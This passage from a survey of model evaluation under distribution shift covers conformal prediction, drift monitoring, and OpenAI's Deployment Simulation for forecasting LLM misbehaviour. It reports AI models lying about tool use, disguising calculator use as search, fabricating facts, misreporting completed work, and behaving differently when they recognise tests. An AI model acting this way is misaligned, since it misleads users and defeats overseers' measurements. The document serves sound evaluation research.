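Both columns fit the original data and the hospital's unlabelled images equally well, so no calculation from those data can distinguish them. Garg and colleagues give a similar example and prove more generally that, for an arbitrary classifier, accuracy on new data can be calculated without new labels only if the assumptions allow just one relation between inputs and labels. If the hospital makes no assumptions, it cannot rule out that the classifier is wrong on every image. For the same reason, the last term of the Ben-David bound could not be estimated without target labels.

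Some assumptions are still much more believable than others. Label shift is a reasonable guess when flags rise suddenly during a known pneumonia outbreak, but not when they rise on the day a new scanner arrives.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It starts with a score for how badly a label fits an image, such as 1 minus the model's probability for that label. Suppose a hospital has 99 labelled images that it did not use for training. It calculates the true label's score for each image, sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as a threshold. For a new image, it reports every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

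If the new image comes from the same distribution, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 earlier scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, so the set contains the true label with at least that probability. This holds however bad the model is, because a bad model produces larger sets. A set with both "disease" and "no disease" is certain to contain the true label but is no use to the doctor in making a diagnosis.

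The 90% is an average over repeated draws of the calibration images. With 99 images, the coverage of the single threshold the hospital uses has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The 90% is also an average over patients. If 2% of patients have the disease, the sets could contain the right answer for 92% of healthy patients and no sick ones, and still reach 90% coverage overall.

Tibshirani and colleagues extended the guarantee to covariate shift in 2019, as Pournaderi (2026) recounts in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*. They weight the calibration scores as in importance weighting, so a bedside image counts four times as much as a standing one when the hospital sets the threshold. They also add the new image's weight at an infinite score, which makes the threshold slightly more cautious. Pournaderi proves that the error in the achieved coverage shrinks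 with the square root of the number of calibration cases only if the average squared weight is finite; the largest weight doesn't matter in itself. In the two-group example, the average squared weight is 1.56, the same factor that reduced 1,000 images to 640.

Without covariate shift or a similar assumption, the problem of indistinguishable hospitals returns. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that two target populations can both match all the available data but need different thresholds. Any rule that covers every class in both populations must give unnecessarily large sets in one of them.

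They solve this by labelling a sample of target cases from each class. For two classes, 90% coverage of each and 95% confidence, their method needs at least 42 labelled cases per class to set a useful threshold. With fewer cases from a class, it includes that class in every set. If only 2% of patients have the disease, a hospital would have to examine about 2,100 randomly chosen patients to find 42 who have it.

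### Holding out whole sites

A developer with data from several sites can get some evidence of how a model will perform at a new site by leaving each site out of training in turn and testing on it, as Fomin did with whole datasets. Holding out the most recent year of data gives similar evidence of how changes over time will affect performance.

Using held-out sites to predict accuracy at a new site assumes that the new site will differ from the old ones in much the same way as they differ from one another. Five teaching hospitals, for example, may be a poor guide to a rural clinic. The number of sites also limits precision. Suppose a classifier's accuracy on five held-out hospitals is 91%, 90%, 88%, 84% and 79%. The average is 86.4%, but a standard 95% prediction interval for a sixth hospital is about ±15 points, and it would be that wide even if those accuracies came from a million images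 per hospital. The interval also assumes that the hospitals' accuracies are independent draws from a normal distribution, which is hard to check with only five hospitals.

Researchers have also designed training methods for unseen sites, often by penalising models for relying on patterns that vary between the training sites. In the DomainBed benchmark, carefully tuned ordinary training could match or beat many of these methods. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, made a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 neural networks on 95 tasks, giving every method the same data splits and tuning budget.

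| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on the target site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a new kitchen (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults under new conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in a new collection of videos | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ordinary training as marginal overall, although the gain on motor faults was 8 points. One method, MOOSA, did best in three of the four rows, but the method that did best on kitchen actions came last on motor faults, slightly behind ordinary training. The figures for the best specialised method therefore somewhat overstate the gain a developer could expect, because a developer without target labels would not know in advance which method to choose. Training on data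 from the target site helped much more in most of these tests.

### A hundred labelled cases

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by labelling some of its own images. Suppose it picks 100 at random and the classifier gets 85 right. The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or 3.6 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±7 points. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 77% to 91%.

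The 7-point margin from 100 labelled images is wider than the 3.3 points of the reweighted score or the 0.8 points of the threshold method on ImageNet, but those two figures are reliable only for the right kind of shift. The 100 labels reflect a changed mix of patients, a rarer disease, a faulty scanner or a new definition equally well, provided that the images are a random sample of the cases that matter and the labels are correct. They are enough to distinguish an accuracy of 90% from one of 70%, but not from one of 85%. They also give very little information about rare outcomes. At a prevalence of 2%, only about two of the 100 patients would have the disease, far too few to estimate sensitivity.

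Prediction-powered inference can use unlabelled images to make an accuracy estimate from labelled ones more precise. Suppose an estimate based on the model's confidence puts accuracy at 88% on 10,000 unlabelled images. On the 100 labelled images, the same method predicts 89%, but the true figure is 85%. The hospital subtracts the 4-point error and reports 84%. The labels correct the bias in the predictions, so the result doesn't depend on the model being well calibrated. The gain in precision is often modest. If the predictions explain a quarter of the variation in which answers are right, the margin of error falls from 7 points to about 6.

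This works only if the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same population. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) addresses cases where the inputs differ between the two sets, for instance because the hospital mostly labelled bedside patients. The hospital must then decide whether to estimate accuracy for the labelled patients, the unlabelled ones or everyone, and correct for the difference.

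A few labels can also improve how the hospital uses the classifier. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends using them to train a second model that predicts where the existing one fails. This can be easier than learning the labels from scratch, and retraining on a small sample may make a good classifier worse.

### Monitoring after release

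Once the classifier is in use, a hospital can run a drift test, which checks whether recent cases differ from earlier ones. Lipton and colleagues run the test on the model's outputs instead of the images, because outputs are much simpler to compare. In their experiments on handwritten digits, this detected label shift better than comparing whole images, and almost as well as comparing the true labels would have. More accurate classifiers made the test more sensitive.

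Suppose the classifier normally flags 26% of images and the hospital takes 1,000 a week. In 95% of weeks without any real change, the share flagged will be between 23.3% and 28.7%, so the hospital could investigate any week outside that range. If disease prevalence rises from 20% to 25%, the expected share rises to 30%, and this check has about an 81% chance of detecting the change in any one week. If prevalence rises only to 22%, the chance is 21%.

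Even if nothing changes, this test will raise two or three false alarms a year. A hospital that ran 20 such tests every week, on variables such as age and scanner settings, would get about 52. The hospital could set a stricter limit that chance alone would exceed in only one week in 1,000, but the weekly chance of detecting a rise in prevalence to 25% would then fall from 81% to 35%.

In a large hospital network with 100,000 images a week, by contrast, the original test would usually detect a rise in prevalence from 20% to 20.5%, which is too small to matter much. Even a real change in the inputs need not reduce accuracy. This classifier, for example, stays 90% accurate at any prevalence.

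Some harmful changes trigger no alarm. When the medical association narrowed its definition of the disease, accuracy fell from 90% to 86%, but the images and flags stayed the same. Kopanitsa's hospital systems became less well calibrated as more of their inputs arrived late or not at all. Tracking missing data is therefore also worthwhile, and it requires no labels.

An alarm is best treated as a reason to label a fresh random sample, since the test cannot show whether accuracy has changed. The hospital also needs to label some images when there is no alarm. Labelling 100 a month would probably reveal within a month that a new scanner had reduced accuracy to 75.6%. The fall to 86% under the new definition would take at least three months of labels to distinguish from chance variation.

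## Can any dataset stand in for the use of a general-purpose model?

A hospital can check an X-ray classifier by labelling a random sample of its own images, because the hospital knows what the classifier is for and which patients it will be used on. A general-purpose language model has no single task. People ask the same chatbot to plan meals, correct code and explain a rash, and companies turn the same model into agents that edit files and send messages. Its uses also change with its abilities, as when people start bringing it large programs to repair once a new version can do so. And users respond to what the model writes, so each reply influences the next message.

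### Why defining a distribution is not enough

A developer could easily define a distribution over every possible input by assigning a probability to each piece of text up to a certain length. The model's average error would then have an exact meaning. But Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that specifying a distribution does not establish that future use will follow it.

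As with the standing and bedside X-rays, the average depends on the mix of cases. If a chatbot is better at cooking questions than at tax questions, its average score rises with the share of cooking questions. Any mix of the two is a valid probability distribution, so only evidence about users can justify choosing one over another.

Conversations make this harder. If a user sends messages u₁, u₂ and so on, and the model gives replies r₁, r₂ and so on, the probability of the whole conversation is:

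P(u₁) × P(r₁ | u₁) × P(u₂ | u₁, r₁) × P(r₂ | u₁, r₁, u₂) × …

A developer can study the factors for the replies by running the model. But the factors for the messages depend on people, and records of an older model show only how people reacted to that model's replies. Mukundan and colleagues add that messages also depend on the interface's design and the user's task, so past conversations alone aren't enough to identify the process that will produce future ones.

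Bean and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone, but people who had a model to help them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group who used their usual resources. Some users gave incomplete information, the models misinterpreted some of what users wrote, and users did not always follow good advice. A test that gives the model a complete description of each case does not measure how often users leave out information or fail to follow good advice.

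Mukundan and colleagues accept that developers may be able to defend a model of the inputs when a system has a narrow use. A chatbot that only rebooks train tickets, for example, receives a limited range of requests. For open-ended use, they recommend testing a range of plausible scenarios and making narrower claims. Anyone who cites an average score as a guarantee should be able to explain which users and interactions the test represents, and why those suit the intended use.

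The simplest such explanation is that people will use the next model much as they used the last one. OpenAI has tested forecasts based on this assumption.

### Replaying recent conversations

OpenAI's method, which it published in June 2026, is called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep everything that came before each message and delete everything after it.
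2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another language model, with fixed instructions, checks each reply for every listed behaviour. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same checks to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

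The method keeps the user's messages and the earlier replies fixed and changes only the last reply. It therefore doesn't need to predict how users will react to the new model, but it can't show how the conversation would have continued. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing information that could identify users. The conversations came from four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 categories, including forbidden content, such as hate, and dishonest conduct, such as lying about using a tool.

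The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, other companies' software that uses the models through the API, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. Much professional use probably falls into these groups. The researchers measured the real rates on the same filtered traffic, so an accurate forecast is not evidence that the method would work for, for example, a bank that has built the model into its own software.

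### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These hard prompts cover nine kinds of forbidden content, which gave 27 changes to predict across three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of those 13, and the hard prompts for 7.

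This advantage rests on only a few cases. The two methods made different predictions in five of the 13 cases, and three of those five concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the hard prompts on that subject, so the hard prompts predicted no change. In addition, nine of the 13 cases came from releases that the researchers studied in hindsight. Across all 27 changes, the simulation correctly predicted 20 and the hard prompts 16.

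Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Some forecasts were much worse. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for five of the 20 categories.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
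|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool to do sums while presenting this as a search. The forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, and it implied a fall from GPT-5.2 when the rate tripled. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a smaller error, a factor of about 3.

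The researchers scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of cases. The simulation scored better than forecasting with the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, contrary to the prediction the researchers had registered in advance. One reason was that many rates had hardly changed, so the old rates were already good forecasts, while the simulation introduced new errors.

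The simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. But a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change. Eight of the 20 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in only five of those eight. Comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one is safer, because an error common to both cancels out. The forecasts of direction for forbidden content used this comparison.

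The audit for unlisted behaviours has been tested less. It would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, but that is one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages, so rare catastrophes still require other tests.

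A forecast can also agree with the measured rate when both are wrong, because the same automated checks are used before and after release. If the checks miss half of all lies about tools, both figures will be half the true rate. Williams and colleagues reused checks that OpenAI had already validated, but some of these work only if the model's written reasoning reveals its intentions. They warn that future models may reason less openly.

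OpenAI studied its own product with private data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the main experiment. The researchers took some precautions against favouring their method. They registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. Six weeks later they replaced these with forecasts from a more realistic simulation, but they had not yet looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes they corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made their method look worse.

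### Changed conversations or an unfaithful copy

A forecast can fail because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. It can also fail because the test environment does not reproduce the product faithfully. For instance, a search tool may return different results in the simulation. After release, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by simulating GPT-5.4 again, this time on its own users' conversations:

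forecast / actual rate = (forecast / simulated rate on the new conversations) × (simulated rate on the new conversations / actual rate)

The first factor on the right reflects the change in conversations, since the model and the test environment stay the same. The second reflects the change in environment, since the model and the source of the conversations stay the same. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the second simulation gives 15 and the actual rate is 30, then the forecast is a third of the actual rate, with a factor of 2/3 from the conversations and 1/2 from the environment. The two factors can also partly cancel, as with the sum in the first section.

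The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that served real users. They say they have since fixed it.

This is encouraging for using old conversations as a proxy, because software is easier to correct than a change in how people behave. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of one product, with much the same tools. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence about a sudden change in what a model can do. A developer preparing to release a model with a new ability would have no recent conversations that used it.

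In the median category, rates of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during these periods, so the variation can't all be due to users. The researchers had drawn conversations from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

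Agents pose another problem because they act on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI's employees had given its coding agent.

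A third model then tried to tell the real continuation of a task from a simulated one. At first, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. Tasks that look real to a language model could still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so simulating GPT-5.4 on its own tasks gives more direct evidence. OpenAI found that the simulated rates roughly matched the real ones within the margins of error. Both tests used software engineering tasks at a single company.

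### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have access to recent private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection, could replace them. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when its makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats.

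There were good reasons to expect this to fail. The conversations were two to three years old, and people who agree to publish their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 conversations and had five OpenAI models write new final replies. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real use. The estimates were off by a factor of roughly 3 on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues report average errors of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

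An error of this size matters less when the rates range from about one in 100,000 to several hundred times that. WildChat can be used to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but is less useful for choosing between similar models. It correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. For dishonest and similar conduct, estimates were off by an average factor of 3.6 when the automated checks had access to the reasoning and 4.0 when they did not. Estimates of how often a model concealed its uncertainty worsened most without that access.

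The estimates were much worse for six categories connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the others. This figure and their average of 3.6 must come from different calculations, because the six make up most of the eight categories behind that average, and an error expressed as a factor can't be less than 1. The six categories were also significantly worse on a separate measure that allows for chance in rare events, so the direction of the difference is better established than its size.

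This is probably because WildChat contains few conversations in which a model uses tools or works through a long task. The comparison may understate the problem for agents, since the real rates came from ChatGPT, where such work is less common than in OpenAI's coding product.

A public collection lets researchers compare models from different companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used a language model to flag replies as misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misconduct. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models.

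So two very different sets of conversations gave almost the same ranking, much as ImageNet and ImageNot did for image classifiers. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well under pressure, or both tests may mostly pick up common faults such as invented facts. In the second case, neither ranking would be good evidence about rare, serious misconduct. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured its own company's models.

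### Safety prompts and ordinary requests

Kaur found that the prompts in two red-team benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, look little like ordinary requests. Kaur compared them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chats. One measure of similarity used the words in each prompt, and the other used a neural network's representation of its meaning. On both, a score of 1 means two prompts are identical.

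The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning, but only about 0.06 to the real queries on both measures. Any collection on a narrow subject would show part of this difference, because ordinary queries cover so many subjects that two picked at random would also have little in common. Kaur also measured the distance between whole collections and found that AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Passing both therefore doesn't show that a model has been tested across the range of real use.

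The real queries in this comparison represent ordinary use. People who attack a model may write prompts much more like those in AdvBench, whose designers intended it to resemble such attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

Prompts chosen because they are risky also can't show how often harm occurs. Mukundan and colleagues describe a physician-led test of four chatbots on 222 medical questions, in which 5% to 13% of each chatbot's answers were unsafe. The test shows that these chatbots can give dangerous advice, but not how often they do so in routine use.

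### When a model recognises a test

An unusual prompt can also be identifiable as part of a test. If the model behaves differently when it detects this, the test itself causes a distribution shift, and the score measures behaviour under test conditions.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 replies to prompts that don't look like tests, and in 10 of every 100,000 replies to prompts that do. If 99% of test cases look like tests, the measured rate will be about 11 per 100,000. If only 5% of real conversations look like tests, the rate in use will be about 96 per 100,000. Reweighting the test cases to match real conversations would not help much, because only ten in a set of 1,000 would not look like tests, and the effective sample size would be about 11.

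Recent models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work in several standard tests and in real conversations, and asked it to classify each record as one or the other. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. The tests covered mathematics, programming and alignment, and some had never been public. Obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, seemed to account for most of the correct answers. The real conversations that it mistook for tests often involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Williams and colleagues note that two studies from 2025 had already found that models show more awareness of being tested in tests than in real use.

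A model that can classify a record when asked may not notice a test unprompted, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote while it worked for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They found such statements in 26.8% of cases in one group of alignment tests, 1.2% of cases in another, 0.018% of real conversations and none of the programming and mathematics tests. These figures are lower limits if the model sometimes recognises a test without writing this down.

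Neither measure shows how much the recognition changed the test scores. An automated judge concluded that such reasoning had affected the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulated conversations, so scores on the alignment tests deserve the most caution. Kaur points out a related problem for teams of testers who measure their success rate on a model known to be unsafe. If the model under test hides its behaviour when it recognises a test and the known unsafe model does not, that success rate will make a clean result seem more reassuring than it is.

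Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, and statements about alignment testing appeared in 0.007% of the simulated conversations. This lack of clues may be a more lasting advantage of Deployment Simulation than its forecasts of individual rates, since evaluators would struggle to write thousands of artificial conversations without a recognisable pattern.

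### Testing a model on one's own work

An organisation that wants to know whether a model can do the organisation's own work has a narrower problem, because it can test the model on tasks from that work. Epoch AI did this with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met that standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

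A month earlier, the same kind of comparison had found no such gap between the previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, put both at 65%. Their index scores were 166 and 164 respectively, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Models with similar index scores therefore performed equally on Epoch's work in October but very differently in November. An index can hide differences partly because it averages across fields. GPT-6 Astra was ahead overall but three points behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

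Each score is the share of the grading criteria that a model's work met. A score of 65% does not mean that a model could take over 65% of the work, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had submitted it. In October, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

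These averages cover few tasks. The October study used 11, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the difference between two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over 11 tasks would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so a 17-point difference could still be due partly to the choice of tasks.

The work also changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the study because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an organisation keeps removing tasks that models can do reliably, the models' average score may stay the same while they take over more of the organisation's work. Keeping the old tasks would show this progress, but the test would gradually become less like the work staff still do.

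Another organisation's tasks can produce a different winner. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, despite its weak results in software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable, and left out others, such as government and real estate. A law firm choosing between the two models would learn more from a few dozen of its own past cases than from either ranking, if it picked the cases at random and its lawyers graded the results without knowing which model produced them.

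## Is there a true distribution for a dataset to approximate?

When a law firm picks test cases at random from its own files, the sample represents a definite collection. Machine learning theory usually treats data as draws from a probability distribution instead, and some researchers deny that such a distribution exists when the data are about people. If they are right, it is unclear what a test score estimates.

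### What the standard picture provides

The standard assumption is that every case, past and future, is an i.i.d. draw from a fixed but unknown distribution P(X, Y). By the law of large numbers, a model's average error approaches its risk, the expected error under P, as the number of draws grows, so a test score estimates a fixed quantity. Bounds such as Hoeffding's limit how far off the estimate is likely to be.

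The distribution also defines the best possible predictor, called Bayes-optimal. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of X-ray, and 5% of the first kind and 40% of the second come from sick patients. With the 0-or-1 loss, the best a classifier that sees only the image can do is answer "no disease" every time, which gives an error of (5% + 40%) / 2 = 22.5%. A classifier with an error of 25% could therefore improve by at most 2.5 percentage points.

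*Lecture notes* (2026), from a course on the theory of machine learning, calls the i.i.d. assumption reasonable for a well-curated dataset. A few images of toads in a collection of cats and dogs would violate it, and so would repeated images, but careful developers can remove both. However, users may still submit photos of toads to a model trained on the cleaned dataset.

Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, point out that nobody can verify, even in principle, the assumption that data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A thousand results that look like independent draws could also have come from a process that is about to change. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) concludes that a learning system can only take the assumption as an axiom, because no finite record implies it.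 This objection is weak on its own, because scientists rely on many assumptions that no finite record implies. Data can also still be evidence against this one, for example if a model's errors rise month after month.

### Two defaults among three borrowers

Höltgen and Williamson (2026) argue in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* that no true distribution exists for data about people, and that talking as if one did is harmful.

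One could define a true distribution as the frequencies in a whole population, such as everyone in the United States over 10 or 20 years. Höltgen and Williamson test this definition with a loan example. Suppose that, among millions of borrowers, only three have a certain combination of very high income and other favourable attributes, and two of them happen to default. The "true" probability of default for such people would then be 2/3. A lender who relied on this figure would reject the next applicant like them, even though people with high incomes generally default less often.

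One more borrower of this kind would change the figure to 50% or 75%. The choice of period can matter just as much. If the three borrowed within 10 years, and only one of nine similar people who borrow in the next 10 years defaults, the figure for the full 20 years is 3 out of 12, or 25%. Nothing in the data makes either period the correct one.

Even an exact figure for the chosen period could mislead the lender. If both defaulters are already in the training data, the only one of the three yet to apply will repay. The standard picture doesn't account for this because it treats each case as a draw with replacement, as if past borrowers could appear again. The lender needs a rule that works well on average, which would judge the next applicant mainly by the many other people with high incomes.

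Groups this small become more common as a model uses more attributes. Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the reference class problem. People usually take someone's risk of lung cancer to be the rate among similar people, but that rate depends on whether "similar" refers to age, country, smoking or diet, and with enough attributes the group contains only one person.

Höltgen and Williamson also measured how much the choice of training period affects predictions from US income records. For each of the four largest states, they trained one model on records from 2017 and another on records from 2014 to 2017, then compared their predictions for people in 2018. When well tuned, the two models were about equally accurate, but around 10% of their predictions differed by at least 10%. Someone who believes in a true distribution could attribute this to estimation error, since the second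 model had more training data and two imperfect estimates of the same thing will differ. The experiment shows that good average accuracy doesn't determine individual predictions, but it can't show whether there is a true value for those predictions to approximate.

Höltgen and Williamson cite the example of Austria's public employment service, which defended a model that helped allocate job training by claiming that it matched people's real chances of finding work as closely as possible. If such chances existed, a low error would suggest that the model was close to them, whatever choices its developers had made. If they don't exist, the developers have to justify choices such as which attributes and years to include. These choices can have large effects. In three large datasets, Höltgen and Nuria Oliver found that leaving out a protected attribute reduced a measure of unequal outcomes between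 groups by 15% to 80%, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

### Counting draws

As an alternative, Höltgen and Williamson keep the population finite and count possible samples instead of assigning probabilities. If two of six borrowers default and a sample contains three of the six, there are 20 possible samples. In 12 of them, exactly one borrower defaults, so the default rate is the same in the sample as among the other three borrowers. Four samples contain no defaulter and four contain both.

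With larger numbers, nearly all splits are close to even. Suppose a model is wrong about 200 of 2,000 borrowers. In about 98% of the ways to divide the borrowers into two groups of 1,000, the model's error rates on the two groups differ by at most 3 percentage points. This follows from counting the possible splits, so it would be true even if nothing in the world were random.

That calculation is for a model fixed in advance, but developers choose a trained model because it fits the sample. Höltgen and Williamson therefore adapt a theorem by Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, which covers every model in a class at once. Let the sample contain l cases and the rest of the population k cases, with k at least as large as l. Let h be the VC dimension of the class, the measure of flexibility that also appears in the Ben-David bound. For any gap ε greater than 2/l:

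share of draws in which some model's error on the rest differs from its error on the sample by more than ε < 9 × [(2l)ʰ / h!] × exp(−ε²l / 4)

The proof uses a second sample of l cases, taken from the rest. If a model's error on the rest differs by more than ε from its error on the first sample, then its errors on the two samples will differ by more than ε/2 for at least half of the possible second samples. The proof can therefore count the pairs of samples with a gap of that size and double the result. On 2l cases, the models in the class can produce fewer than 1.5 × (2l)ʰ / h! different patterns of right and wrong answers. For each pattern, such a gap occurs in at most a fraction 3 exp(−ε²l / 4) of the ways to split the cases. Multiplying 2, 1.5 and 3 gives the 9 in the formula.

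For linear rules with nine inputs, h is 10. If ε is 10 percentage points, the sample needs a little over 41,000 cases for the bound to fall below 5%. Vapnik's original bound, which assumes a distribution, requires just as many. Dropping that assumption therefore requires no extra cases here, but it doesn't make the guarantee any easier to use.

### The draw that history makes

The theorem does not show whether the actual sample is one of the exceptions. Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge that treating all possible draws as equally likely is an additional assumption. This assumption is often doubtful, because the sample consists of past cases and the remaining cases include future ones.

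Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 borrowers took out their loans before a recession and the other 1,000 afterwards. The model is wrong about 50 of the first group and 150 of the second, a gap of 10 percentage points. Fewer than one in a billion of the possible ways to split the borrowers into two equal groups would produce a gap that large. But a lender who trained the model before the recession and used it afterwards would get this split.

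Evaluators can avoid the problem for cases that already exist by using random numbers to choose the sample. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) develops this approach. Because the randomness comes from the sampling procedure, estimates for the rest of the population are unbiased even if the model describes the world poorly. The hospital that labelled 100 randomly chosen images relied on the same reasoning. The approach does not extend to future cases, such as next year's patients, because they cannot yet be sampled. Where nobody controlled the selection, Meng's identity can measure how unusual the actual draw was, but only if the population average is known from another source.

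Raginsky and Recht leave probability until the end of the analysis. They start from an inequality between two finite datasets:

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + dissimilarity between the datasets

For certain models that fit the old cases exactly, the error on the new cases is at most the product of two quantities. The first is how much a model's answers can vary on the new inputs while its answers on the old inputs stay the same. The second is the dissimilarity between the datasets, measured by how much more complex the simplest fitting model must become to fit both. Developers can't calculate this dissimilarity in advance because it depends on the new labels, but it turns the vague assumption that the future will resemble the past into a precise statement they can check later. Anyone who wants a probability can then work out how often the dissimilarity would be small under i.i.d.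 sampling.

### Probability as an idealisation

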